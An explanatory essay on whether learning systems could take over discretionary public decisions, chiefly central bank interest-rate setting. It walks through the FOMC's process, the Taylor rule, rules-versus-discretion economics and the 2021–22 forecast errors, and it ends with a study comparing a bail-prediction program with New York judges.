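# Delegating discretionary public policy decisions to learning systems

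## How interest rates are set and what a learning system is

A discretionary decision is a public decision that the law leaves to an official's judgement within a stated purpose. Examples include decisions about whether to block a merger or grant parole. The best-known example is a central bank's choice of interest rate, which affects what nearly everyone in a country pays to borrow. A learning system is a program whose behaviour comes from data or experience rather than from instructions written by hand. For more than a decade people have asked whether such a system could set interest rates, either alone or alongside the officials who do it now, and the same question arises for other discretionary decisions. Much of the argument depends on how a committee of people sets rates today.

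### One decision from start to finish

The policy rate is the short-term interest rate that a central bank sets. In the United States it is the federal funds rate, which banks pay to borrow reserves from one another overnight. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve (or Fed), sets a target range for this rate that is a quarter of a percentage point wide.

In 1977, Congress wrote three goals for monetary policy into law: "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates". The text appears in the Federal Reserve's *Section 2A. Monetary policy objectives* and contains no numbers. Since 2012, the Fed has interpreted "stable prices" as inflation of 2 percent a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Reserve’s Mandate* (2025). It has no matching figure for employment because, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy*, the highest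 sustainable level depends largely on things other than monetary policy, may change over time and may not be directly measurable. Congress also lets the Fed choose the level of the interest rate it sets, as the Congressional Research Service's *Monetary Policy and the Taylor Rule* points out.

That committee is the Federal Open Market Committee, or FOMC. It has twelve voting members: the seven governors of the Fed's board in Washington, the president of the New York Reserve Bank, and four of the other eleven regional bank presidents, who take turns. The presidents without a vote attend and speak all the same. The Federal Reserve's *What is the FOMC and when does it meet?* gives the timetable as eight scheduled meetings a year, about six weeks apart, with extra ones if events require. (Kevin Warsh, who became chairman in 2026, has announced that one of the eight meetings in 2027 will deal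 with strategy alone and take no vote on the rate.)

The meeting of 15–16 September 2026 is a useful example because the committee changed the interest rate. In July it had voted 9–3 to leave the rate at around 3.6 percent. ABC7 Chicago's *Federal Reserve leaves interest rate unchanged in 9-3 vote* (2026) listed Beth Hammack of the Cleveland Fed and Neel Kashkari among the dissenters who wanted a quarter-point rise.

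The Philadelphia Fed's *A Day in the Life of the FOMC* describes the usual preparation for a meeting. Two weeks ahead, the regional banks publish a summary of what businesses in their districts report. The week before the meeting, the board's economists circulate a detailed forecast, and by that Friday members usually also have a paper giving the case for and against each policy option.

The meeting opens with a report on financial markets. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) record that in September the manager of the Fed's trading desk told members that investors saw a quarter-point rate rise as very likely. The staff then reviewed the economy. They estimated inflation at 3.8 percent in the year to August, or 3.4 percent without energy and many foods. They attributed the rise in inflation over the previous year mostly to past tariff increases, more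 expensive energy and inputs, and the effect of the AI building boom on the price of technology goods. Unemployment was 4.1 percent.

After the staff present, the members speak in two rounds. In the first, they describe the economy as they see it. "It can cover anything they want", Raphael Bostic, then president of the Atlanta Fed, explained in the bank's *Getting Out the Vote* (2021), giving inequality and international markets as examples. Regional presidents report what local executives have told them. Much of this material never reaches a statistical table, and anyone designing a replacement would have to decide what to do with it. In the second round, each member argues for one of the options and comments on the wording of the public statement. The chairman sums up and proposes a decision, members question it, and the twelve vote. In September they voted 12–0 to raise the range to 3¾–4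 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's statement (2026).

The announcement goes out the same day with the tally and the names of any dissenters, and the chairman takes questions from the press. Minutes follow three weeks later and full transcripts after five years. The chairman also testifies before Congress twice a year.

The Fed carries out the committee's vote by changing the interest it pays on the reserves that banks keep with it. A bank has little reason to lend for less than the Fed pays, so the overnight rate moves too. Rates on short-term business debt and floating-rate loans follow quickly. Rates on mortgages and other long loans depend more on where people expect the policy rate to go over the life of the loan, so they can move before the committee acts. Share prices and the exchange rate also shift. Households and firms then change what they spend, which affects employment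 and, later, prices.

The last part of the chain is slow. According to the magazine Financial Advisor, a rate-setter has to forecast conditions six to twelve months ahead, so in September 2026 the committee was aiming at the economy of spring and summer 2027. Six weeks after the rise, in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), Warsh could report only that credit had tightened for some businesses and households, and that he was "unwilling and unable" to call overall conditions tight. The committee held the rate that day to wait for more information. Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026) gives the vote as 10–2, with Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack preferring another quarter-point rise. The committee had split 9–3 two meetings earlier and agreed at the meeting in between, though its members had the same mandate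 and the same staff briefings.

### The output gap, the neutral rate and the Taylor rule

The output gap and the neutral rate come up constantly in these debates. Economists cannot observe either one, so they estimate both, and the estimates change. The output gap is the percentage difference between what the economy produces and what it could sustain. A gap of −2 means that output is 2 percent below the sustainable level, which normally goes with higher unemployment. By a rule of thumb called Okun's law, each point of output gap corresponds to about half a point of unemployment. The neutral rate is the interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy.

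In 1993 John Taylor, an economist at Stanford, put them into a formula that has served as the reference point ever since. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, offered it as a representative example of the rules that were doing well in economic models:

i = 2 + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y

Here i is the policy rate, π is inflation over the past year and y is the output gap, all in percent. The 2 at the front is Taylor's assumed neutral rate after inflation, and adding π turns it into an ordinary market rate. The 2 inside the bracket is the inflation target. If inflation is 3 and the output gap is −2, the formula gives 2 + 3 + 0.5 − 1 = 4.5 percent. With inflation at 2 and no gap, it would give 4 percent. The extra point of inflation adds one and a half points, and the weak economy subtracts one.

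Inflation enters the formula twice, so each extra percentage point of inflation raises the rate by 1.5 percentage points. The extra half point matters because borrowers care about interest after inflation. If the central bank raised its rate by less than the rise in inflation, borrowing would become cheaper in real terms when it should become more expensive.

Taylor found that the formula closely tracked what the Fed did from 1987 to 1992, except in 1987, when the Fed cut rates after the stock market crash. It tracks the Fed much less well in 2026. With the staff's August inflation figure of 3.8 percent and an assumed output gap of zero, it gives a rate of 6.7 percent, far above the 3¾–4 percent range that the committee chose. Part of the difference might come from the neutral rate, which may no longer be 2 percent, and part from a judgement that some of the inflation would pass without further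 action, which the formula cannot take into account. According to the Federal Reserve's *Policy Rules and How Policymakers Use Them*, the committee regularly consults several such rules, whose results the staff report before each meeting, but follows none of them mechanically.

A loss function does a different job. The Taylor rule turns data into a decision, while a loss function is a formula that scores outcomes, so that two ways of setting rates can be compared by their results. A common one is

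L = (π − 2)² + λy²

where a lower score is better and λ (lambda) is the weight on the output gap relative to inflation. With λ at 1, inflation of 3 and a gap of −2 score 1 + 4 = 5. Squaring makes a miss of two points four times as bad as a miss of one, and it makes inflation of 1 percent exactly as bad as inflation of 3. To compare policies, an economist adds up the scores over many quarters, usually counting later quarters for a little less. Taylor's own comparison of rules was similar in spirit: he ranked them by how stable they kept prices and output across simulations of the seven largest rich economies.

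### Three kinds of learning system

A learning system acquires its behaviour during training. The system contains adjustable numbers called parameters. In the simplest case, a training procedure feeds in historical data and alters the parameters until the outputs fit what happened. *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes* (2025), a report from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, describes the aim as correct prediction on new data, with less emphasis on how the system arrives at its predictions.

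A system with enough parameters can reproduce past data, including its random variation (noise), so a good fit to that data is weak evidence that the system will forecast well. Researchers therefore test it on data held back from training, which is called out-of-sample testing. For example, they might train a model on the years up to 2015, have it forecast inflation for 2016 to 2019, and compare the forecasts with actual inflation. A large drop in accuracy between the training years and the held-back years is the usual sign that the model has learned noise.

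Forecasting models are the most familiar kind of learning system in central banks. They use data to predict things such as next quarter's growth or the chance of a recession. A random forest, one popular type, combines many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. A neural network, another type, passes numbers through layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections. The BIS report describes a random forest that picks out social media messages about prices and sorts them by whether they point to higher or lower inflation, which gives a daily measure of what the public expects. It also describes a neural network that splits services inflation into the parts due to inertia, expectations, the output gap and outside price pressures. Forecasting models like these don't choose the interest rate, but they influence the choice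 when a committee trusts their forecasts.

Reinforcement learning goes further, since its output is the decision itself. It trains a program by trial and error to maximise a reward. For interest rates, the trials take place in a simulated economy, because thousands of trials in a real one could cause recessions. In each round, the program receives the state of the simulated economy, say inflation of 3% and an output gap of −2%, and sets a rate. The simulation's equations then determine the next quarter's inflation and output, and the program receives a reward, typically the negative of the loss function. Over many thousands of simulated quarters, training adjusts the program's parameters to favour choices that led to higher rewards, including rewards that arrived several quarters later. The result is a learned policy, a mapping from data to decisions. It has the same role as Taylor's formula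 but is often too complex to write as a formula. The unseen data used to test it are usually new random shocks or a second simulated economy built on different assumptions, so the test measures performance only in simulation.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are very large neural networks whose basic training is predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. BIS's *Artificial intelligence and the economy* (2024) explains that a user can give them a new task in plain language, with few or no examples, whereas earlier systems needed separate training for each task. They can also take in speeches, minutes and business anecdotes that a numerical model cannot use directly. When BIS researchers trained open models further on thousands of central bank speeches and papers, accuracy at parsing monetary terms rose from roughly 50–60 percent to about 90 percent. Someone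 could give such a model the staff's briefing papers and ask it for an interest rate and its reasons. It is harder to test fairly than a forecasting model, because its training text may already include accounts of how the test period turned out.

### The proposal to automate the decision

People wanted to take rate setting away from officials long before these systems existed. By 1960 the economist Milton Friedman was arguing for a mechanical monetary policy in which the money supply would grow at a fixed rate. Taylor published his formula in 1993, but wrote in the same paper that operating a policy rule "requires judgment and cannot be done by computer". *From Friedman to Taylor* (Nelson, 2025) examines Taylor's part in the revival of such rules during the 1990s. In the early 2000s, when Alan Greenspan chaired the Fed, the Congressional Research Service's *Formulation of Monetary Policy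 by the Federal Reserve* discussed whether a simple rule should replace the committee.

Learning systems entered the discussion in the 2010s. The blogger Charles Fitzgerald called for a bot to run the Fed in August 2013, and around 2016 the press took up the idea of a "robo-Yellen", named after Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair. Financial Advisor quoted Andrew Lo of MIT and the computer scientist Michael Kearns, who were hopeful, and David Wilcox, the Fed's head of research, who was doubtful. Fitzgerald wrote about the idea again in 2019, 2021 and January 2026. On 26 November 2026 the New York Times published an essay by Sebastian Mallaby, Greenspan's biographer, in favour of an algorithmic Fed, using a system he called Milton. Fitzgerald welcomed the essay three days later in *The Bots Are Coming for the Federal Reserve* (2026).

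## Discretion, fixed rules and learned policies

Sebastian Mallaby presumably named his algorithmic Fed "Milton" after Milton Friedman, about whom he wrote kindly in his essay, as Fitzgerald noted. Friedman wanted a computer to control the money supply, but it would have done the same thing every month regardless of the data, so it would have had nothing to learn. The old arguments for taking decisions away from officials therefore apply only in part to a system that learns from data.

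### What discretion is

The law leaves a discretionary decision to the judgement of an official, who decides at the time, in light of the situation. The FOMC has this freedom because its statutory goals of "maximum employment" and "stable prices" rule out very few interest rates, and its announcements at one meeting don't bind it at the next.

In a 1956 essay that scholars long thought lost, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected the use of "discretion" to mean doing as one likes. According to Shaw's *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, Hart placed discretion between arbitrary choice and the application of a definite rule. The official has to reason, and to do so within constraints. A governor who voted for a rate rise on a coin toss would be using a legal power but not exercising discretion in Hart's sense.

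Discretion is also different from expertise. An actuary who calculates pensions under a statutory formula needs expertise but has no discretion, while a newly appointed minister may have discretion over a policy without knowing much about it. So if a program forecasts inflation better than the Fed's staff, the Fed has a reason to use its forecasts, but not yet a reason to let it choose the interest rate. Discretion also differs from independence, which depends on who can overrule the decision. Until 1997, Britain's finance minister set the interest rate with full discretion but no independence from the government.

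Economists define discretion by whether policymakers are committed to future decisions. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, define discretionary policy as selecting the decision that is best given the current situation. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, define purely discretionary policies as "the subset of rules that involve no guarantees about the government's future behavior". On either definition, a committee that followed Taylor's formula for ten years would still have discretion if it remained free to stop.

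A traditional policy rule has two features that people tend to conflate. It is set in advance, and it is simple enough for anyone to work out what decision it will produce. A learned policy can have the first feature without the second. Once training stops, its parameters are fixed and the same data produce the same interest rate, so nobody exercises judgement at the meeting. But if the policy is a neural network with a million parameters, the only way to find out what it would do with inflation at 9 percent and an output gap of −6 is to run it. Its owners can also retrain it overnight without changing any law. A learned policy of this kind is therefore neither discretion nor the kind of rule Friedman had in mind.

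### Friedman's computer

In *A Program for Monetary Stability*, a 1962 talk, Friedman (1965) proposed a simple rule: the money supply would grow at a fixed rate, for example a third of one percent a month, whatever was happening in the economy. He rejected other ways of limiting officials' discretion. He thought the gold standard was costly, and unworkable because no country would accept its discipline. He also opposed instructing the Fed to keep prices stable, because the link between money and prices was too loose over short periods to guide the Fed's daily decisions.

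Friedman took his evidence from the years 1929 to 1933, when banks failed in waves and the US money stock fell by a third. The Fed had the power to stop this. George Harrison, the head of the New York Fed, pleaded for large bond purchases that would have supplied the banks with cash, but a committee that had just grown from five members to twelve kept voting him down. Friedman thought the ablest and most public-spirited people might have made the same mistakes, so he opposed giving a few people so much power.

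Friedman (1984), in *Monetary Policy Structures*, told members of Congress that he had been wrong to think he could persuade the Fed to follow his rule. Following it would make the Fed a modest accounting agency without prestige ("you might as well replace it with a computer"), which he said was in no official's interest. Mankiw (2007), in *Mac or PC?*, reproduced one of Friedman's last interviews, in which Friedman still favoured the computer but said that it depended very much on the programming. He granted that a wise and talented manager would sometimes do better than a fixed growth rate, but thought this would be rare.

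Friedman's inflation forecast at the same 1984 session showed the rule's weak point. He said that new types of bank account had led people to hold about 11 percent more money than before, so he had marked the money figures down by 8 percent before making his forecast. He expected inflation of 6 to 8 percent by the end of the year, but it was about 4 percent. A computer running his rule would have made no correction at all. The relation between money and spending became so unreliable in the 1980s that few economists now defend a fixed growth rate.

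The argument for a fixed rule also had a gap, because officials with discretion could choose steady money growth if it was the best policy, and could depart from it on the rare occasions when another policy was better. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* recounts that discretion therefore seemed to dominate any rule until 1977.

### Why good officials can still produce too much inflation

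Kydland and Prescott assumed that officials understood the economy and wanted exactly what the public wanted. They showed that even then, choosing the best action every time could turn out worse than following a rule.

"Rules Rather than Discretion" gives the example of a flood plain. The government would rather nobody built there, but once houses are up, its best option is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this and build. If the government could bind itself never to protect the houses, people would not build them. Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an invention exists, the public gains most from letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would have less reason to invent. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that is best at the outset is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

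Barro and Gordon worked through the case of inflation. A common version of their model gives officials this loss function:

L = ½(π − π*)² + ½λ(b(π − πe) − k)²

This loss function resembles the one in the previous section, and the halves only simplify the algebra. The inflation target is π*, and πe is the inflation that people expected when they agreed wages and set prices. If inflation exceeds πe, wages lag behind prices, firms hire more people and output rises by b points for each point of unexpected inflation. So b(π − πe) is the output gap. The new term, k, is the amount by which officials would like output to exceed its sustainable level. Barro and Gordon point out that taxes and unemployment benefits tend to hold employment below the efficient level, which gives even well-meaning officials a reason to want higher output.

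Take a target of 2 percent, with λ = 0.5, b = 1 and k = 2. The losses work out as follows.

| Inflation people expect | Inflation officials deliver | Output gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | 2.25 |

If everyone expects 2 percent, officials do best by letting inflation run to 2.67. But people understand what officials are after, so they will not go on expecting 2. Expectations rise until officials no longer gain by exceeding them. To find that point, set the derivative of the loss with respect to π to zero, treating πe as given:

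(π − π*) + λb(b(π − πe) − k) = 0

When people's expectations are right, π equals πe and the equation reduces to π = π* + λbk, which here is 2 + 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 3. The country gets an extra percentage point of inflation every year and no extra output. Officials cannot fix this just by deciding to deliver 2 percent, because once people expect 3 percent, doing so causes a recession and a loss of 2.25.

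The commitment problem left for a machine to solve could be quite small in practice. Barro and Gordon were writing after the inflation of the 1970s, but from the mid-1990s to 2020, US inflation averaged about 2 percent without a binding rule. Reputation may explain part of this. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, showed that officials who face the same public year after year can have reason to restrain inflation, with results somewhere between discretion and the ideal rule. Officials may also have stopped aiming for more output than the economy can sustain.

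### Whether a machine would solve the problem

The Richmond Fed connects Friedman's computer with this later work, arguing that a central bank that can commit to a rule can shape what markets expect, which makes its job easier. In *Optimal Algorithmic Monetary Policy*, Zhang and Liu (2021) describe centralised monetary policy as often "inconsistent, untrustworthy, and unpredictable". They see a promising remedy in stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a steady price) whose supply is set by code on a blockchain, a public record shared among many computers.

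Handing the decision to software does not by itself solve this problem. Kydland and Prescott's paper criticized a computational method, optimal control theory, which finds the best action at each step given the current state. Reinforcement learning draws on the same mathematics. Economic planning, they wrote, is "not a game against nature but, rather, a game against rational economic agents". A program that works out the best rate afresh each quarter, taking expectations as given, ends up at 3 percent just as the committee does, however clever it is. It can avoid this if the people in its simulated training economy form their expectations from its whole policy, so that a habit of surprising them lowers its reward.

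A machine therefore solves the commitment problem only if the public can verify what it is running, nobody can change it secretly, and its objective lacks the bias k.

Kydland and Prescott wanted rules that were "simple and easily understood", so that any departure would be obvious. Rogoff, in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, warned that a complicated rule becomes ineffective if only the government finds monitoring it worthwhile. A neural network is complicated, but the public could still check whether a central bank had followed it. If the bank published the trained parameters and the data for each meeting, anyone with enough computing power could rerun the calculation and compare the result with the announced rate, without understanding the network, which is not possible with a committee's decision. The check would fail if the inputs included confidential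 reports on banks or numbers that staff had adjusted by judgement. Forecasting the rate would be harder than checking it. A firm negotiating next year's wages needs some idea of how the rate would respond to events that have not happened yet, and it would have to run many scenarios itself or trust somebody who had.

The bank can fairly easily rule out secret changes to the program by publishing a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single parameter. The fingerprint does not protect against changes in the input data.

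The bias k is the easiest of the three to remove on paper. The common loss function in the previous section has no k in it, so a program that minimised that function would deliver 2 percent in the example without any commitment device. The same is true of people, as Barro and Gordon remarked in a footnote that discretion would produce the ideal result if policymakers regarded the natural rate of unemployment as good enough. Software has the added advantage that the public can read its loss function, whereas they have to guess a central banker's aims from the career choice, friends and past statements that Rogoff lists. A language model asked for an interest rate loses this advantage, since nobody wrote down a loss function for that task.

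Even if the loss function leaves out k, errors in the data can have the same effect. If the staff's estimate of sustainable output is two points too high, the program treats a normal economy as two points short. The arithmetic is then the same as with k = 2, and inflation settles at 3 percent.

Economists have proposed remedies that keep a human in the job. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, suggested appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. In the example, a banker with λ at 0.25 would lower inflation from 3 to 2.5 percent. But when oil suddenly becomes expensive, such a banker lets employment fall further than the public would want, so Rogoff concluded that the ideal weight on inflation is large but finite. Setting k to zero in a program avoids that trade-off, because λ can stay where society wants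 it. In a simple model, adjusting the target of a human central banker also avoids it. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* proposes that the government set the target below the inflation rate it wants, by the amount of the bias. In the example, officials told to aim for 1 percent would deliver 2.

### Who can retrain it or switch it off

Legislatures are unlikely to install a system that nobody may ever retrain or switch off, so discretion moves from the people who set the interest rate to the people who control the program. Once wages reflect an expectation of 2 percent inflation, those people can gain from loosening policy, and the public knows it. Even software that runs on a blockchain can be stopped, as happened when the stablecoin TerraUSD collapsed in May 2022 and the operators of its blockchain halted it. Friedman faced the same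 difficulty in 1984, when a questioner asked what would happen if Congress decided it wanted more money growth. He answered that he preferred a constitutional amendment, and that without one, if Congress wanted more money there would be more.

Rogoff discussed a similar complaint about independent central banks, that the bank is "a mere veil" and the government will overrule it as soon as they seriously disagree. He took this seriously but thought it underrated delay. Changing a central bank's powers takes hearings and debate, and creditors, who lose from inflation, have allies in the legislature who will use every right they have to stall. A delay can be enough to remove the government's reason for overruling the bank, because surprise inflation benefits the government only while wages and prices are stuck at their old levels. If the change takes longer than that, wages and prices will already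 have adjusted. Kydland and Prescott suggested waiting two years before any new rule took effect.

Commitment comes in degrees. *Policy Maker's Credibility with Predetermined Instruments for Forward-Looking Targets* (2020) models it with a number q between 0 and 1. At zero, policymakers are certain that someone else will soon replace them, so they ignore the future. At any higher value, they give some weight to expected inflation. For a learning system, the equivalent of q depends on how long a change takes and whether the public knows about it in advance. If engineers can install a new version quickly and without notice, there is almost no commitment. If a change requires an act of Congress and a year's notice, the commitment is substantial, though Congress could protect a written rule in the same way.

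Delay in overriding a policy is also dangerous. Rogoff argued that no drafter can foresee every shock, and that a vague emergency clause invites abuse. This problem is worse for a learned policy, because its owners cannot tell by inspecting it what it would do in a war or a pandemic. They will want a quick way to override it, but making the override quicker weakens the commitment to the policy.

### Four hard cases

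| System | Settled before the data arrive? | Can the public predict it? | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency board | Yes | Yes, given the foreign interest rate | New law, usually in a crisis |
| Taylor rule written into law | Yes, apart from the estimates it needs | Largely | New law, or new estimates |
| Neural network with frozen weights | Yes | Only by running it | Someone replaces the file |
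| System that updates itself monthly | Only if the training procedure is fixed too | Hardly | Every month |

A currency board issues local money only in exchange for a foreign currency at a fixed price, so local interest rates have to follow foreign ones. Hong Kong has used this rule to tie its currency to the US dollar since 1983, so its interest rates depend heavily on the discretion of the twelve voting members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. Even a clear rule with legal force lasts only as long as abandoning it looks worse than keeping it. Argentina wrote a similar arrangement into law in 1991 and abandoned it in January 2002, in the middle of a depression.

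If Congress wrote the Taylor rule into law, the formula would be fixed, but whoever estimated the output gap would still have discretion, because each point of difference in that estimate moves the rate by half a point. Friedman described the Fed using similar freedom after Congress required it in 1975 to announce its money growth targets a year ahead. By Friedman's account, the Fed gutted the requirement through "base drift", measuring each new target from wherever the money stock had ended up, and by keeping several definitions of money so that it could shift between them.

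A neural network's weights are its trained parameters, and freezing them means training has stopped. A frozen network whose output involves no randomness meets the economists' test for a rule, since nobody picks the best action at the time. But no legislator voted on what it does at 9 percent inflation. People used their discretion earlier, when they chose the training data, the simulated economy, the loss function and which of several trained versions to install, and those choices apply at every later meeting.

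Strictly speaking, a system that updates itself every month still follows a rule if its training procedure is fixed and fully automatic. Its mapping from data to decisions keeps changing, but the procedure and the program together make up one very large rule that turns the whole history of the data into an interest rate. Barro and Gordon held that the presence or absence of precommitment separates rules from discretion more than the amount of information a rule takes in. In practice, people would use discretion in deciding which data to include and whether to accept each new version.

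Even a fully automatic version could drift. Kydland and Prescott described how in 1977, with economists doing what the software would do now. The economists estimate a model, compute the best policy, see people adjust to it, and estimate again. In most of the cases Kydland and Prescott tried, this process converged on a policy that was the best choice at every step but still worse than a good rule. In some, it never settled and made the economy less stable. With the numbers used earlier and k still at 2, a program retrained after each round of wage bargaining would produce inflation of 2.67 percent, then 2.89, then 2.96, approaching 3, even though no one had decided to break a promise.

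## The argument for handing over the decision, and the decisions it fits

In May 2024 the economist Paul Sheard told Vasant Dhar, a New York University professor who hosts the podcast Brave New World, that monetary policy-making "seems tailor-made" for eventual automation. The Bretton Woods Committee's *AI bots could be coming for the central bank's reaction function* (2024) summarises his reasons. Central banks have clear goals, tools for reaching them, models of how their decisions affect the economy, and plenty of past data. With what other supporters have added, the argument runs like this:

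1. The law sets the goals, so the machine does not have to choose them.
2. The central bank has a known instrument, the policy rate.
3. Economists have models that link the rate to the goals, and decades of data for training and testing a system.
4. A machine can take in far more information than a committee can, and find more connections in it.
5. A machine does not give in to political pressure, get tired, or treat the same situation differently on different days.

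Therefore a well-trained system would come closer to the goals than the committee does, and the government should let it set the rate.

### Who holds the premises, and how well they stand up

Sheard made the points about goals, tools, models and data. The point about information comes from a blog post by Dhar, which the economist Scott Sumner quotes on Econlib. Dhar had asked some central bankers over lunch whether AI could do their work. He meant a system that would draw on every past decision, statement and forecast, all the data available at the time, and everything published on the subject. By the end, the group felt that such a system might model the economy better than they did, but they still wanted humans in the job so that there would be someone to blame.

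In the sentence of his essay that Fitzgerald quotes, Mallaby wrote that "the time for an algorithmic Fed has come" and gave advances in AI as the reason.

The claim that machines are steadier than people comes partly from jokes. In *Let a Bot Run the Federal Reserve* (Platformonomics, 2021), Fitzgerald reprinted his mock press release from August 2009, in which President Obama nominates a bot called Monet 3.0 as Fed chairman to bring "stability and consistency to monetary policy". He added that a bot would not have an insider trading problem; two regional Fed presidents had left in autumn 2021 after disclosures about their personal trading. The research firm Macro Hive put delegation on its list of unlikely but important events for 2025, and argued that politicians could then no longer accuse central banks of bias or trying to sway elections.

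Some of these premises are weaker than they look. The policy rate is the main instrument only when it is well above zero. From December 2008 to December 2015, and again from March 2020 to March 2022, the Fed held its rate near zero and relied on buying bonds and making promises about future rates. A system that could only set the rate could have done little in those nine years. Fatigue hardly affects a committee that votes eight times a year, though it might affect a judge who hears cases all day.

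Political pressure is a more serious matter. In *Central Banks in a Bind*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode recorded about two weeks after the September 2026 rate rise, the economist Adam Posen noted that President Trump had very loudly opposed the rise and that the committee had gone ahead anyway. Mallaby, a co-host, asked whether a pause just before the midterm elections would look political. Posen thought most people would see it as prudent. If a published program produced the pause, anyone could check that the election was not among its inputs, although politicians could still pressure whoever controls the program.

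The claim about information has the widest support, including from people who have not proposed handing over any decisions. Fed chairman Kevin Warsh expects AI to fundamentally change monetary policy by improving forecasts, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Chair Warsh says AI will fundamentally change how monetary policy is made* (2026). "We torture data with old-fashioned models", he said of the Fed's current attempts to find the underlying trend in inflation. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, said that machine learning could spot inflation pressures and breaks in the economy sooner but would not replace human expertise, as investingLive (2025) reported. Both men can accept all of Dhar's claims about information and still keep the committee, since better forecasts would help a committee too.

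Sumner accepts that AI has a lot to offer, but he would rather rely on a market in which traders bet on the total amount of spending in the economy. If AI forecasts are good, traders will use them, and the market price will combine the forecasts of many AI systems and many people. He doubts that any one system could forecast better than that price. A reader of his post objected that once traders trust the central bank to hit its target, they have no reason to bet against it, so the price stops reflecting news about the economy and moves only when they think the bank has lost control. Sumner replied that his version avoids this problem, because traders would in effect be forecasting the interest rate needed to hit the target. His proposal is a useful check on the case for handing the decision to a machine, because it starts from the same premises about goals and information but leads to a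 different institution.

### What central banks got wrong in 2021 and 2022

The argument for handing over a decision depends on how well people make that decision now. Supporters usually point to the inflation that followed the pandemic, which the major central banks badly underestimated.

| Forecast | Inflation forecast (%) | Actual inflation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fed, December 2020, for late 2021 | 1.8 | about 5.5 |
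| Fed, December 2021, for late 2022 | 2.6 | about 5.5 |
| European Central Bank, December 2021, for 2022 | 3.2 | 8.4 |
| Bank of England, November 2021, for the coming peak | about 5 | 11.1 |

The Fed's forecasts here are the median of what its policymakers expected, and the actual figures beside them are the first published estimates. The forecast errors affected policy. In December 2021 the median policymaker expected a policy rate of 0.9 percent at the end of 2022, but by then the committee had raised it to 4¼–4½ percent. It first raised the rate in March 2022, when US consumer prices had risen almost 8 percent in a year.

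These errors are large, but they don't show how a learning system would have done. Private forecasters surveyed in early 2021 also expected inflation of around 2 percent. Part of the 2022 error came from the jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, which was not in anyone's economic data the previous December. A system trained on US data from 1990 to 2020 would have had very few examples of high inflation and none of an economy reopening after a pandemic. In *When artificial intelligence becomes a central banker*, Danielsson argues more generally that the data central banks collect may contain no information about the next burst of inflation.

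Macro Hive argues that after 2022 central banks largely gave up on forecasting inflation and began to react to the latest figure. Its index of the Fed's language, built with a large language model, depends almost entirely on recent inflation data. If the Fed's committee only reacts to the latest figure, there may be little reason not to let a machine do it.

But if that is true, the job doesn't require a learning system, because Taylor's formula already reacts to recent inflation. With inflation at 5.5 percent and an output gap of zero, it gives a rate of 2 + 5.5 + 1.75 = 9.25 percent for the end of 2021, when the actual rate was close to zero. A fixed rule would therefore have raised rates much sooner than the Fed did, but also much higher than turned out to be necessary, because the Fed got inflation below 3 percent by the end of 2023 with a rate that peaked at 5¼–5½ percent, and without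 a recession. A learned policy would be worth having if it could start raising rates as early as the formula and stop as early as the committee, but we can't tell from the record of 2021 and 2022 whether it would.

Central bankers are also hard to grade by results, because some have much worse luck than others. In *Has U.S. Monetary Policy Really Improved?*, Barnichon and Mesters (2026) use a method designed to compare monetary policy across different economic conditions over 150 years. Their earlier working paper, *Evaluating Policy Institutions*, judged policymakers by how well they reacted to the shocks they faced, and found no real improvement over the first hundred years but a large one in the last thirty. A machine would therefore have to beat officials who are much better at the job than the ones Friedman complained about.

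In 2026 people accused the Fed of being late again. Posen said in the podcast that it was "way behind" on inflation and did not need much more information. He expected three more quarter-point rises by April 2027, though he did not mind whether the next one came in October or December. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, had said that week that there was no urgency and the Fed had time to gather information. The Fed paused in October, consistent with Williams's view, and it is too early to say who was right.

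Posen and Williams saw the same published figures but disagreed about how much of the inflation would go away by itself, and perhaps about how much risk to take with employment. A learning system would have given one answer instead of two, but only because its designers had settled those questions beforehand.

### Judges and bail in New York

The best evidence that a learning system can beat officials at a discretionary decision comes from the criminal courts. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home to await trial. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues, 2018) covers 758,027 defendants for whom New York City judges made this decision between 2008 and 2013. State law required the judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court, so the objective was unusually clear.

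The team trained a program on court records of released defendants and their later behaviour. It resembled a random forest, except that each new tree corrected errors left by the ones before. It used the defendant's current charge, age and criminal record, including any earlier missed court dates, but not race. The team then tested it on cases left out of the training data.

Judges had released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the program ranked in the riskiest 1 percent. Of those released, 56 percent missed a court date, compared with about 15 percent of all released defendants. In a simulation, the program could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in missed court dates.

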